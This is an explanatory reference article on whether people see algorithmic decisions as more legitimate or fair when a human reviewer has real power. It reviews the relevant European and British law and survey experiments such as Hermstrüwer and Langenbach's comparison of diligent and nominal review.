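# Does perceived legitimacy depend on how much power a human reviewer of algorithmic decisions really has?

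## What does it mean for a human reviewer to have real power?

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, set credit limits and select people for investigation. Many also have a person review the algorithm's output before the decision becomes final, or take up the case if somebody complains. Laws in many countries call for such a reviewer, and organisations often mention having one. What reviewers can do, and what they actually do, varies greatly between offices. Researchers in psychology, public administration and computer science have run experiments to find out whether the people affected by the decisions care about that difference.

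Suppose a woman applies for housing support, software scores her as ineligible, and she receives a letter of refusal with the line "An officer has reviewed this decision." That line would be true whatever power the officer had and however the review was done, so she cannot tell from it whether the officer could have granted her claim or only made a recommendation to someone else. She also cannot tell whether the officer opened her file or looked only at the score, whether the review took ten seconds or half an hour, whether the officer has reversed dozens of refusals this year or none, or whether officers review every claim or only a sample.

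The woman is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The officer is the reviewer, a person who stands between an algorithm's output and the final decision, or whom people can turn to after that decision is made.

### What surveys measure

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker or procedure has the right to decide and deserves acceptance, even when the outcome is bad for them. The definition includes bad outcomes because almost anyone will accept a decision that brings them money. To measure perceived legitimacy, a survey might ask people to rate statements such as "The office has the right to make this decision" or "I would accept the decision even if I disagreed with it" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

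Procedural fairness is how fair people find the process behind a decision, apart from its outcome. A typical survey item would be "The office handled the claim fairly." Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose work one cannot check. Researchers measure it by asking respondents whether the office is competent and honest, or whether they would let it make such a decision.

Legitimacy, fairness and trust are separate judgments, and a person can make one without the others. The woman may think the housing office is entitled to decide but find its procedure unfair. She may trust software to add up her income more reliably than a tired clerk would, yet deny that it has the right to refuse her a home. Her neighbour may think the procedure is fair but distrust the office because it lost his papers last year.

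Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies with more than 25,000 observations and found wide variation in what researchers meant by fairness. Most of the studies dealt with distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what. Some computer scientists reduced procedural fairness to which personal data the algorithm uses, whereas social scientists usually included factors such as consistency and whether a decision can be revoked. A survey that asks only about input data cannot capture what the officer did. Almost all the studies came from Western democracies, including 23 from the United States. Most experiments on human review measure fairness, trust or choice, and few measure legitimacy itself, so each result applies primarily to the outcome, sample and year of its study.

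### Five things that "human review" can hide

The reviewer's power has at least five parts.

- *Final say* is formal authority to make the binding decision, whether or not the reviewer uses it. It differs from *discretion*, the reviewer's real freedom to depart from the algorithm's output. An officer with final say has little discretion if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and an awkward talk with a supervisor.
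- *Frequency of independent examination* is how often the reviewer goes into the evidence and forms a view of her own.
- The *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the algorithm's output.
- *Time per case* needs no definition, though an average can hide a few long reviews among hundreds of short ones.
- *Coverage* is whether the reviewer sees every case, a sample, or only the cases of people who complain.

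Four imaginary housing offices, with made-up figures, show how freely these vary.

| Office | Officer's authority | Claims an officer sees | Seen claims the officer examines independently | Time per claim | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Final say | All | Almost none | 20 seconds | 1% |
| B | Final say | All | All | 30 minutes | 1% |
| C | Final say | 2%, after a complaint | All | 30 minutes | 30% |
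| D | Advice to a manager | All | All | 30 minutes | 0% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, even though nobody in A looked at the files and the officers in B may have gone through every one and found the software nearly always right. The officers in C seem to have the most power, but they change only 0.6% of all decisions (30% of 2%), a smaller share than the officers in A change. In D the officers do everything a claimant could want, but the manager follows the software anyway. The time officers spend can also change independently of the other measures. If the officers in A began to spend half an hour on each refusal, but only to word a kind letter, the claimant would be no closer to an independent look at her claim.

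Office A is a clear case of nominal review, where review formally exists but reviewers seldom examine cases independently or change the outcome. Office B shows why an override rate alone cannot establish that a review is nominal.

Real reviewers with similar formal authority also behave very differently. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes American judges who were free to ignore risk scores and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. He also describes London police who had no duty to follow a facial recognition system, yet judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. By his reading of the research, people who override algorithms typically make outcomes worse. A reviewer can therefore have the power to change a decision without the skill to improve it, and a claimant might reasonably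 care about both.

### Why the law cares

In data protection law, the presence of a human can determine which rules apply. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in Britain, distinguishes two roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it is also a compliance task in itself.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. As Green points out, the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a superficial human step to escape the rule. To prevent this, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, issued guidance requiring human involvement to be more than a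 "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. The guidance therefore covers final say, independent examination and, loosely, the override rate, but it sets no minimum override rate or review time.

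The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22, but they are not law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own.

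Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 of its version. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers may do so by regulation for particular kinds of case.

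Classifying a decision as lacking meaningful human involvement now has fewer consequences than before, because the new restrictions mainly concern decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Making representations is a form of what psychologists call voice, the chance to state one's case to a decision-maker.

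The same section sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A 20-second click in office A would seem to satisfy that wording, but it would be much less likely to count as "meaningful".

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. These requirements cover what overseers must be able to do, but they don't set how often overseers must do it.

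Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if those systems are already on the market or in service by the relevant start date.

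Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. None of the seven defined that term precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and avoid depending on it.

### Two expectations and a way to compare them

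More broadly, Green argues that oversight rules give governments a false sense of security and legitimise faulty algorithms, because reviewers cannot do what the rules assume. Whether a reviewer's presence also reassures the public is an empirical question that this policy argument does not settle, and there are two rival expectations about it.

One expectation is that people discount weak review. They want a human because a human can notice that the software misread a payslip, or that the claimant has just left a violent partner, and can act on it. A reviewer who never acts doesn't provide this benefit, so once people learn how little the reviewer does, their legitimacy ratings should fall towards those for a fully automated decision. The rival expectation is that the reviewer's presence is enough. People may feel that a human owes them at least a glance, want a named person they can hold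 responsible, or not think much about procedure beyond whether a person was involved. In that case, ratings should stay high even after people learn how little the reviewer does.

The second expectation is easily confused with ignorance. A claimant who reads "An officer has reviewed this decision" and imagines half an hour of careful work values the real review she wrongly believes she got, not nominal review. A fair test has to tell people how weak the review is and then see whether they still rate it above no review at all.

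Studies use different scales and scenarios, so some common measure helps. The one used here is the retained share, the part of the rating gain from full human review that a weaker form of review still earns:

retained share = (rating with weak review − rating with no human) / (rating with full review − rating with no human)

Suppose respondents rate the fairness of a fully automated refusal at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, a refusal after a ten-second review at 4.5, and one after full review at 5.0. The ten-second review adds 1.5 points and full review adds 2.0, so the retained share is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. A share of 1 means that a reviewer's mere presence raises perceived fairness as much as full review does, and 0 means that it adds nothing. The share could fall below 0 if people find a sham review more offensive than an openly automated decision.

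The retained share is this reference's own calculation from published averages, and researchers in the field do not report it. It is very imprecise when the ratings for full review and no human review are close. If full review scores 3.2 and no human review scores 3.0, a weak review at 3.1 has a retained share of 0.5, but an error of 0.1 in the weak review's rating would change that share to 0 or 1. The share cannot be interpreted if people rate the automated decision as highly as full review, or higher. Studies also differ in what they count as "full review". Finally, an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone half discounts weak review, or that half the people discount it entirely and the other half do not discount it at all.

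Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of study. The first is the vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short scenario and rate it. One group might read that software refused the housing claim, another that an officer studied the file and agreed, and a third that an officer approved the refusal in ten seconds. Because the groups are assigned at random, a clear difference in their average ratings must come from the wording. But respondents may interpret the wording in ways the researchers did not intend, for example by taking ten seconds to mean that the case was easy.

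In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researchers randomise independently. A respondent might choose between two housing offices that differ in who has the final say, how long a review takes, how often the software errs and how long claimants wait, then repeat the task with several new pairs. The researchers can then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an office, averaged over the other features. This suits the five parts of reviewer power well, because one study can vary them separately. But respondents only compare procedures, so a respondent may pick the better of two even if she would not accept a refusal from either.

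## How much does it help simply to say that a human is involved?

The retained share means little unless human review raises ratings. Researchers usually estimate that gain by telling one group that a human is involved and another that no human is. They rarely say what the human can do.

### Gains in public decisions

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, report one of the few experiments in which people were asked about legitimacy by name. In this US study, 294 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read 30 short vignettes in which a computer program makes a public decision: which potholes to fix, how to share out school funding, where police should patrol, which care a patient gets under public health insurance, or which prisoners to release early. Each vignette mentioned an error rate of between 10% and 50%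 and ended with a sentence on governance. In one version the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision", in another it "notifies citizens that a computer program makes the decision", and in a third it "hires a professional to oversee the decision". Respondents used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a scale from −100 to +100.

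Decisions with neither notice nor oversight averaged −26.4, those with notice −3.9, and those with the hired professional 8.9. The 35-point gap between the lowest and highest figures overstates what the human adds, because respondents could object to the lowest-rated decisions for their secrecy as well as their lack of oversight. In a regression, which separates the effect of each feature of the vignette, the professional added about 11 points compared with notice alone, or roughly a twentieth of the scale.

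In the same regression, each extra ten percentage points of error lowered a program's legitimacy by 10.8 points, so the 11-point gain from hiring the professional was about as large as the gain from cutting errors from 30% to 20%. The vignettes never describe the professional correcting a decision, but they mention the errors before the oversight, so some respondents may have assumed that the professional would reduce the errors. The professional's job is also a little unclear. Waldman and Martin list the wording as "privacy professional", but their sample vignette has only "professional". A privacy specialist would presumably check how the program handles data, not whether it kept the wrong prisoner in jail.

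The gain from oversight also depended on the decision, and tended to be larger where more was at stake. Waldman and Martin had expected it to be smallest where most was at stake. To measure the stakes, they had asked a separate group of 400 people how critical each decision is for somebody's life.

| Decision | How critical people thought it | Legitimacy gain from the professional, compared with notice |
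|---|---|---|
| Potholes | −8 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| School funding | 42 | 8.7 |
| Police patrols | 42 | 16.8 |
| Health services | 67 | 12.7 |
| Parole | 66 | 19.0 |

Saying that a human was involved helped more for police patrols than for health services, even though people considered patrols much less critical, so stakes alone cannot explain how much it helps, even within this experiment.

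A further 305 people rated vignettes in which humans made the same decisions, and their average rating was −8.7. A program with an overseer therefore scored higher than people deciding by themselves. But the comparison overstates the programs' advantage, because the human vignettes didn't mention oversight and included just as many mistakes. Each step up in the error rate also lowered ratings more for humans than for programs (14.8 points against 10.8), as did using data on people's web browsing (22.8 against 8.3). The −8.7 is a rating of unsupervised and fairly careless officials, so it doesn't measure the value of full human review.

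Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, examined a much bigger decision with finer measures. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel read about the EU's annual budget of about €160 billion. The budget was the same for everyone, and only the description of who decides on it varied. In the human version, the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states and the European Parliament then debate it. In the hybrid version, an AI system calculates the best distribution of the money, and the political institutions then debate, negotiate and, if necessary, adapt the proposal. In the algorithmic version, the AI system does the same calculation, the European Court of Auditors audits the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner receive it for signature.

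Respondents rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate, which is close to procedural fairness. They rated the algorithmic version clearly lower than the human one, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.15), and the hybrid did not differ significantly from the human version. The pattern was the same for whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and felt satisfied with it. No version scored highly on whether citizens could take part in the process or influence it, but the human version scored highest, the algorithmic version lowest, and the hybrid in between. On whether the process would achieve the budget's stated goals, the human and algorithmic versions differed significantly, but the hybrid did not differ significantly from either.

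The retained-share formula can be adapted to these results by substituting the human version for full review and the algorithmic version for no human. The hybrid then keeps about 80% of the difference between the two on process, all of it on acceptance and 47% on participation. This is only an analogy, because a parliament that debates and rewrites a budget is not a weak reviewer.

The algorithmic version also involves humans. Auditors check the AI's work and two senior politicians sign it, which is close to what critics of nominal review complain about. Respondents noticed some political involvement. On a five-point question about how large a role politicians and political institutions played, they gave the algorithmic version 2.6, the hybrid 3.4 and the human version 4.5. The audit and signatures added less to perceived legitimacy than a debate did, and it is impossible to tell whether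 they added anything, because Starke and Lünich had no version without them.

*AI in the Public Eye* reports a survey experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants on automated assessments of families' needs in child welfare services. The researchers randomly varied whether the service disclosed the algorithm and whether a human took part. Both disclosure and human involvement considerably improved the perceived legitimacy of the decisions. However, civil servants are in a position much closer to the reviewer's than to that of a parent under assessment. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with a representative sample of Finnish citizens in spring 2024. They predicted that human involvement would help there as well, that citizens would be more reluctant than officials to leave decisions to an algorithm, and that citizens would care more about disclosure.

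Two other experiments measured trust. Naomi Aoki's 2021 online experiment, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, dealt with AI in nursing care planning. She concluded that this assurance matters for public trust in AI. For *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Orbán and Stefkovics surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Respondents trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in every field except investment.

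### A null result and a reversal

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people recruited online about Kim, who applies for a bank loan and gets a rejection by email a few hours later. Half read that the process was fully automated. The other half read that it combined an algorithm with human expertise, with a bank employee overseeing the decision if the algorithm's confidence was low. Participants then rated procedural fairness on seven items.

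Oversight made no detectable difference (p = 0.95). Yurrita and colleagues had planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so this test could have missed a small one. They therefore also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. They call this moderate evidence of no effect, which seems right.

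Participants rated the procedure as a good deal fairer when Kim could contest the rejection. In one form of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would look at the application again. In another, a different human would make a new decision from the information already on file. The two forms raised perceived procedural fairness by about the same amount. Some of this gain almost follows from how fairness was measured, because the item that rose most was about whether the decision can be corrected. Having a human handle the appeal seemed to improve ratings on one item, ethicality, though the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

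In their written comments, 75 of the 267 people asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the vignette already had an overseer. Some wanted a human to handle borderline cases or talk to the applicant, and 13 thought a human should always make the final decision. They may have wanted a different kind of human involvement from what the employee in the vignette provided.

Mireia Yurrita, who led the loan study, reports a later one in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). In that study, which used interviews and a large survey, human intervention did raise perceived fairness. The decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the origin of the data all affected how people saw the intervention. She concludes that human intervention should mean more than having a person make the final decision.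 Her 2023 result therefore applies to one kind of overseer in one kind of process, and she no longer treats it as the general rule.

In medicine, adding a human to an AI system has not always raised ratings to the level of a human alone. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 2,280 participants read identical advice under different labels. Participants rated advice labelled as coming from a physician and an AI together as less reliable and less empathetic than advice labelled as a physician's alone, and they were less willing to follow it. Because the comparison is with a physician working without AI, it measures the effect of adding AI. Starke and Lünich found no such drop when people rated the fairness of the EU budget process. Medical advice also differs from a refusal of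 benefits in that the patient can ignore it.

Involving a human can make a decision seem less reasonable. China's Health Code, a COVID-19 system that could lead to quarantine, combined an algorithm's assessment of a person's risk with officials' discretion. For *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper of August 2026, researchers asked people to judge a quarantine decision in a situation where they were confident that they posed no risk. The final decision was made either by a big-data model alone or by an algorithmic process with a human in the loop. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

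*Power in the Loop* defines legitimacy by behaviour, as whether people are willing to express discontent at the decision, but its main result concerns whether the decision seemed reasonable. The two can differ. Somebody may find a quarantine order absurd and keep quiet because complaining is risky. Somebody else may complain because an official took part and, unlike a model, might listen. It could therefore be wrong to take the first person's silence as a sign of legitimacy or the second person's complaint as a sign of its absence. The finding on reasonableness is easier to interpret, and it is closer to fairness than to the belief that the authorities have a right to decide.

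### Why the results differ

The gap between potholes and parole in the American results suggests that stakes may affect how much human involvement helps. Yurrita and colleagues also varied the stakes, by having Kim borrow either for a house or for a holiday. Participants agreed that the stakes were higher for the house, but oversight made no difference to perceived fairness for either loan. The two loans differ less in stakes than potholes and parole do, so this is not a strong test of whether stakes matter in general. It does show that high stakes aren't enough to make a human overseer valuable.

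The wording of the human's role may matter more. Waldman and Martin's professional oversees "the decision", which suggests that somebody looks at each one, whereas the bank employee sees only the cases in which the algorithm has low confidence. Readers could not know whether Kim's case was one of these, and those who realised that Kim may have had no human review had little reason to give the bank credit. This explanation would be more convincing if human review of every decision reliably made people think the process fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a human supervised every decision, and Wang and colleagues, who ran it, also found no evidence of such a gain. But they also cite Nagtegaal, who found that combining humans and algorithms could raise procedural fairness for public employees subject to managers' decisions.

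One might also expect people to value a human who decides over a human who only watches. The studies don't line up that way.

| | People rated the process higher with the human | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| Human watches | Professional overseeing US public decisions | Bank employee overseeing loans |
| Human decides | Politicians adapting the EU budget | Officials in the Health Code process |

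The distinction can't explain the split on its own. It could still matter if everything else were held constant, since the studies also differ in country, year, measure and much else.

Responses also vary between groups, and the Chinese evidence is the most informative on this. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were more likely to see full automation as more legitimate, while Communist Party members leaned towards human involvement. The researchers take this to mean that disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate and that party members expect discretion to work in their favour. The loan study found weaker signs of a similar concern about human bias. In it, 39 participants volunteered that algorithms help remove such bias, and oversight slightly lowered ratings of the process's consistency and freedom from bias, though again in an analysis that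 the researchers had not planned. In Hungary, people with a good understanding of AI, few worries about privacy or an open personality were less put off by automation. An average effect near zero may therefore hide opposite reactions to human involvement in different groups.

The studies also differ in what people were judging, though this has received less attention. Waldman and Martin's respondents, like Starke and Lünich's, judged a general arrangement, such as a parole system or a budget process. In the loan and Health Code studies, people judged one decision that had already gone against somebody. People judging a general arrangement can expect an overseer to catch mistakes. Once Kim has the rejection email, or a healthy person has the quarantine order, the overseer has either let the decision through or never looked at it, so having one may reassure people less. This would fit the finding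 that Americans penalized humans more heavily for errors. No experiment here tests the idea directly, and it is unclear whether the Finnish and Hungarian results fit it. If it is right, it matters a good deal, because perceived legitimacy is about accepting decisions that go against you, and the clearest gains come from people who were not judging such a decision.

### What respondents imagine the human doing

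Waldman and Martin note that the term "human in the loop" covers a wide range of practices. They suggest that having a human in the loop may reassure people because they believe someone is checking the results. If so, respondents in their study raised their ratings by 11 points because of checking they had imagined.

This means we can't tell where the 11 points belong in the retained share. If respondents pictured a professional who goes through every parole file and reverses the bad decisions, then 11 points is the value of full review, and a quick glance at each file might keep only a little of it. If they pictured only the quick glance and were satisfied with it, then 11 points is the value of weak review, and full review might be worth more, or the same. The ratings would be identical in both cases, so a larger sample would not help to tell them apart.

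Starke and Lünich came closer to measuring what people pictured by asking them about the politicians' role. Even so, a rating of 3.4 out of 5 could mean that politicians often make small changes to the AI's budget, or that they seldom change it but could reject it. Researchers could easily ask respondents how many decisions out of a hundred they think the human looked at, and how many she changed. They could also state the human's power in the vignette and vary it, as a few studies have done, including Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's and a conjoint experiment with job seekers.

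## Do people mark a procedure down when the human usually follows the algorithm?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) ran the closest direct test in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them how often an official looks into a case before deciding it. Each participant read about the same procedure in three settings, in random order. In one, the police predict where violent assaults will happen and may then search everybody in a small area for weapons. In another, a school admissions board estimates whether an applicant will graduate. In the third, a case manager estimates where a refugee is most likely to find work and places her there.

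The procedure came in four versions, and each participant saw only one of them.

| Version | Who analyses the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN | The official | The official |
| HIGH | The algorithm and, in every case, the official | The official |
| LOW | The algorithm and, in some cases, the official | The official, usually from the algorithm's analysis alone |
| MACHINE | The algorithm | The algorithm, and the official cannot override it |

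The official has discretion and the final say in both HIGH and LOW. The two versions differ only in how often the official examines a case independently. LOW states, "The decision will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone." That sentence makes it hard to assume that the official reviews every case carefully, which participants could assume in the studies that only mention a human.

After each setting, participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). They also rated how accurate they expected the prediction to be, and how much they would want the procedure used in their own case and for the general public.

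### A discount and a remainder

| Version | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| HIGH | 5.20 |
| HUMAN | 4.89 |
| LOW | 4.84 |
| MACHINE | 4.64 |

People marked the procedure down when the official usually followed the algorithm. LOW scored 0.36 points below HIGH (p < .001), a small effect by convention (r = .121). LOW still scored 0.20 points above MACHINE (p = .031), an even smaller effect (r = .044).

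With HIGH as full review and MACHINE as the version without human review, the retained share is

(4.84 − 4.64) / (5.20 − 4.64) = 0.20 / 0.56 ≈ 0.36

An official who usually follows the algorithm therefore adds about 36% as much to perceived fairness as one who examines every case. Regression estimates in the appendix imply similar shares for the other two questions, 34% for wanting the procedure in one's own case and 37% for wanting it used for the public.

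This partly supports both expectations, because people discount weak review but still give it some credit. The 36% estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the standard errors in the appendix gives a 95% range of about 4% to 65%. The top of that range is well below 100%, so the discount is hard to doubt, but the bottom is close to zero, so the credit may be very small.

The gap between LOW and MACHINE is also uncertain because the test behind p = .031 treats all 4,794 ratings as independent. Every participant gave three ratings, and someone who is generous about policing will tend to be generous about schools too. In an appendix, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach repeat the comparisons with one averaged rating per person. The gap between HIGH and LOW remains significant (p < .001), but the result for LOW and MACHINE depends on the method. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and is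 used in the main text, gives p = .195, while a t-test, which compares averages, gives p = .046. A regression that allows for repeated ratings and controls for participants' backgrounds gives p = .017. A small gap between LOW and MACHINE probably exists, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gap between HIGH and LOW.

The retained share also depends on what counts as full review. With HUMAN as the benchmark instead of HIGH, it would be 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. That is the share of its fairness advantage over full automation that an all-human office would keep if it introduced an algorithm and let its staff rely on it. HIGH is the better benchmark for the value of review because it has the same algorithm and formal authority as LOW.

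### The apparent tie with human decisions

LOW and HUMAN differed by only 0.05 points, which was not significant (p = .168). An earlier discussion paper, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), reported that people perceived the two as "equally fair". The published article uses the more careful phrase "not perceived as differently fair", but it still suggests that people don't care much whether a human does all the work or a machine does most of it.

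The more careful phrase is the right one, because a test can miss a real difference. The standard errors in the appendix are consistent with HUMAN being anywhere from about 0.23 points fairer than LOW to 0.14 points less fair. A difference of 0.23 would be nearly as large as the gap between HUMAN and MACHINE. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own power analysis, 400 people in each group gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.27 points, or more under a stricter threshold for significance. To show that LOW and HUMAN are equally fair, they would have had to name a difference too small to matter and then rule out anything larger.

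The separate settings make equality look less likely still.

| Setting | HUMAN | HIGH | LOW | MACHINE | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 | 46% |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 | 27% |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 40% |

In school admissions, people rated a human decision 0.29 points fairer than LOW (p = .004). In policing, they rated LOW 0.23 points fairer than the human decision, but this gap was not significant (p = .288). The overall tie comes partly from averaging these two opposite gaps, and only refugee placement was close to a tie on its own (p = .582).

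The police results are odd because participants thought an officer deciding alone was no fairer than a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A board of several people makes the school decision, which may explain why participants were happier to leave that one to humans. How much fairness a human adds seems to depend on who the human is. But participants rated HIGH above every other version in policing, so many who were wary of an officer acting alone apparently still wanted one to examine each case alongside the algorithm.

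In all three settings, HIGH scored higher than LOW, and LOW scored 0.16 to 0.24 points higher than MACHINE. No single setting gives firm evidence that LOW differs from MACHINE, with p-values between .034 and .199 depending on the setting and the test. For the same reason, the differences between the three retained shares are too uncertain to interpret, so the data can't show that people tolerate weak review more in policing than in schools.

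### How much of this is about accuracy?

Participants might prefer HIGH simply because they expect two analyses to produce fewer mistakes than one. Their accuracy ratings, also on a seven-point scale, partly fit that explanation. They expected HIGH to be the most accurate (5.20), followed by LOW (5.01), HUMAN (4.90) and MACHINE (4.83). HUMAN and MACHINE did not differ significantly.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach then compared fairness ratings among people who gave similar accuracy ratings. Much of HIGH's lead over HUMAN disappeared, and the rest was only marginally significant (p = .063). MACHINE remained about as far below HUMAN as before, so participants objected to full automation for some reason other than expected errors. HIGH also stayed ahead of LOW (p < .001), so accuracy can't fully explain why participants rated weak review as less fair either.

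After the same adjustment, LOW scored below HUMAN, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = .067). Their overall scores may have been similar because the algorithm made LOW look slightly more accurate than an unaided official, while the official's absence from most cases made it look less fair, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, people might rate LOW below HUMAN once they learned that its algorithm was bad. In school admissions, where people seemed to value human judgement most, LOW and MACHINE scored almost the same after the adjustment (p = .588).

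This analysis is less reliable than the main comparison because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach randomly assigned the four versions but not participants' beliefs about accuracy. Participants rated accuracy just after fairness, so some may have called a procedure accurate because they already liked it. A better design would state the error rate in the vignette and vary it, as Waldman and Martin did.

### How weak is the review in LOW?

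The official in LOW is not just a rubber stamp, because she still analyses some of the cases. Participants could imagine that these were the difficult ones, which many people would regard as a sensible division of labour. Among the made-up offices of the first section, LOW falls between office A, where officers examine almost nothing, and office B, where they examine everything. No version in the experiment gives an official the final say but has her examine no cases.

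The remaining 0.20 points are also hard to attribute to one cause, because moving from LOW to MACHINE removes both the official's occasional analysis of cases and her power to override. If the points come entirely from the analysis, formal authority that nobody uses would add nothing. For purely nominal review, 36% is therefore better read as a likely upper limit than as an estimate.

MACHINE also includes humans, but they can't change what the algorithm decides. A senior police officer collects the information on past assaults and receives the algorithm's assessment, the school board interviews the applicant, and the case manager interviews the refugee. Every version in the experiment therefore involves some human contact, and the retained share measures what weak review adds to a procedure in which officials are already visible. MACHINE still came last overall, which counts against the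 idea that people are content as long as an official appears somewhere in the process. But without a version that removes the officials completely, we can't tell whether their presence helped a little.

Participants knew how often the official would do her own analysis, but not how often she would disagree with the algorithm. An official in HIGH could study every file and still agree with the algorithm every time. Whether people would rate her as highly after hearing that depends on what they take her agreement to mean.

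The sample probably affected the overall level of the ratings. Men made up 63% of it, and nearly eight in ten participants had a four-year college degree or a professional degree. Men and better-educated people gave higher fairness ratings. All four versions scored above the midpoint of the scale, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take this as a sign that people find all of them acceptable. A more typical group of Americans might give lower ratings. The differences between versions are more reliable than the levels, because random assignment spread the same kinds of people across all four, but a different population could still react to LOW differently.

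The experiment measured fairness rather than perceived legitimacy. The question closest to legitimacy was whether participants would want the procedure used in their own case, but it is easier to want a procedure before knowing the result than to accept it after losing.

### What people believe doctors can do

*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) relates people's beliefs about human reviewers to their opinion of automation. It uses survey answers from 3,915 members of a panel designed to represent the Dutch population. Respondents said how far they agreed that more automated decision-making in healthcare will be fairer, and how confident they were that physicians can tell AI-created content from human-created content.

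On average, respondents rated fairness at 3.10 out of 7 and their confidence in physicians at 3.13, neither of which is high. Respondents with more confidence in physicians tended to expect more fairness from automation. This confidence was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness among the five attitudes and habits in the analysis, but the link was weak. A respondent one standard deviation more confident in physicians rated fairness about 0.17 points higher (standardised coefficient .115).

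Westerbeek and colleagues treat this confidence as a stand-in for human oversight. They conclude that people find automated decisions fairer when they believe clinicians can engage critically with an algorithm's output and control it. That conclusion goes well beyond the question they asked, because a doctor could be good at recognising AI-written text without having the authority to depart from an AI system's diagnosis, or the reverse.

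Even with a better question, a correlation would be weaker evidence than the American experiment. People who trust hospitals may think well of both doctors and new medical technology without one opinion causing the other, and the analysis did not account for trust in institutions. Liking the idea of automated care could also lead people to assume that doctors will cope with it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach avoided both problems by randomly assigning people to read about either the diligent official or the one who usually follows the algorithm.

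### When the letter is a refusal

Langenbach's next study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. All three receive a letter turning them down.

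Some participants saw letters signed "Meyer", and others saw letters saying that the decision was completely automatic and involved no human. The experiment therefore varies whether a human decides, but not how much power a human reviewer has. Participants never learned whether Meyer used software, let alone how often he followed it, so we can't calculate a retained share from these results.

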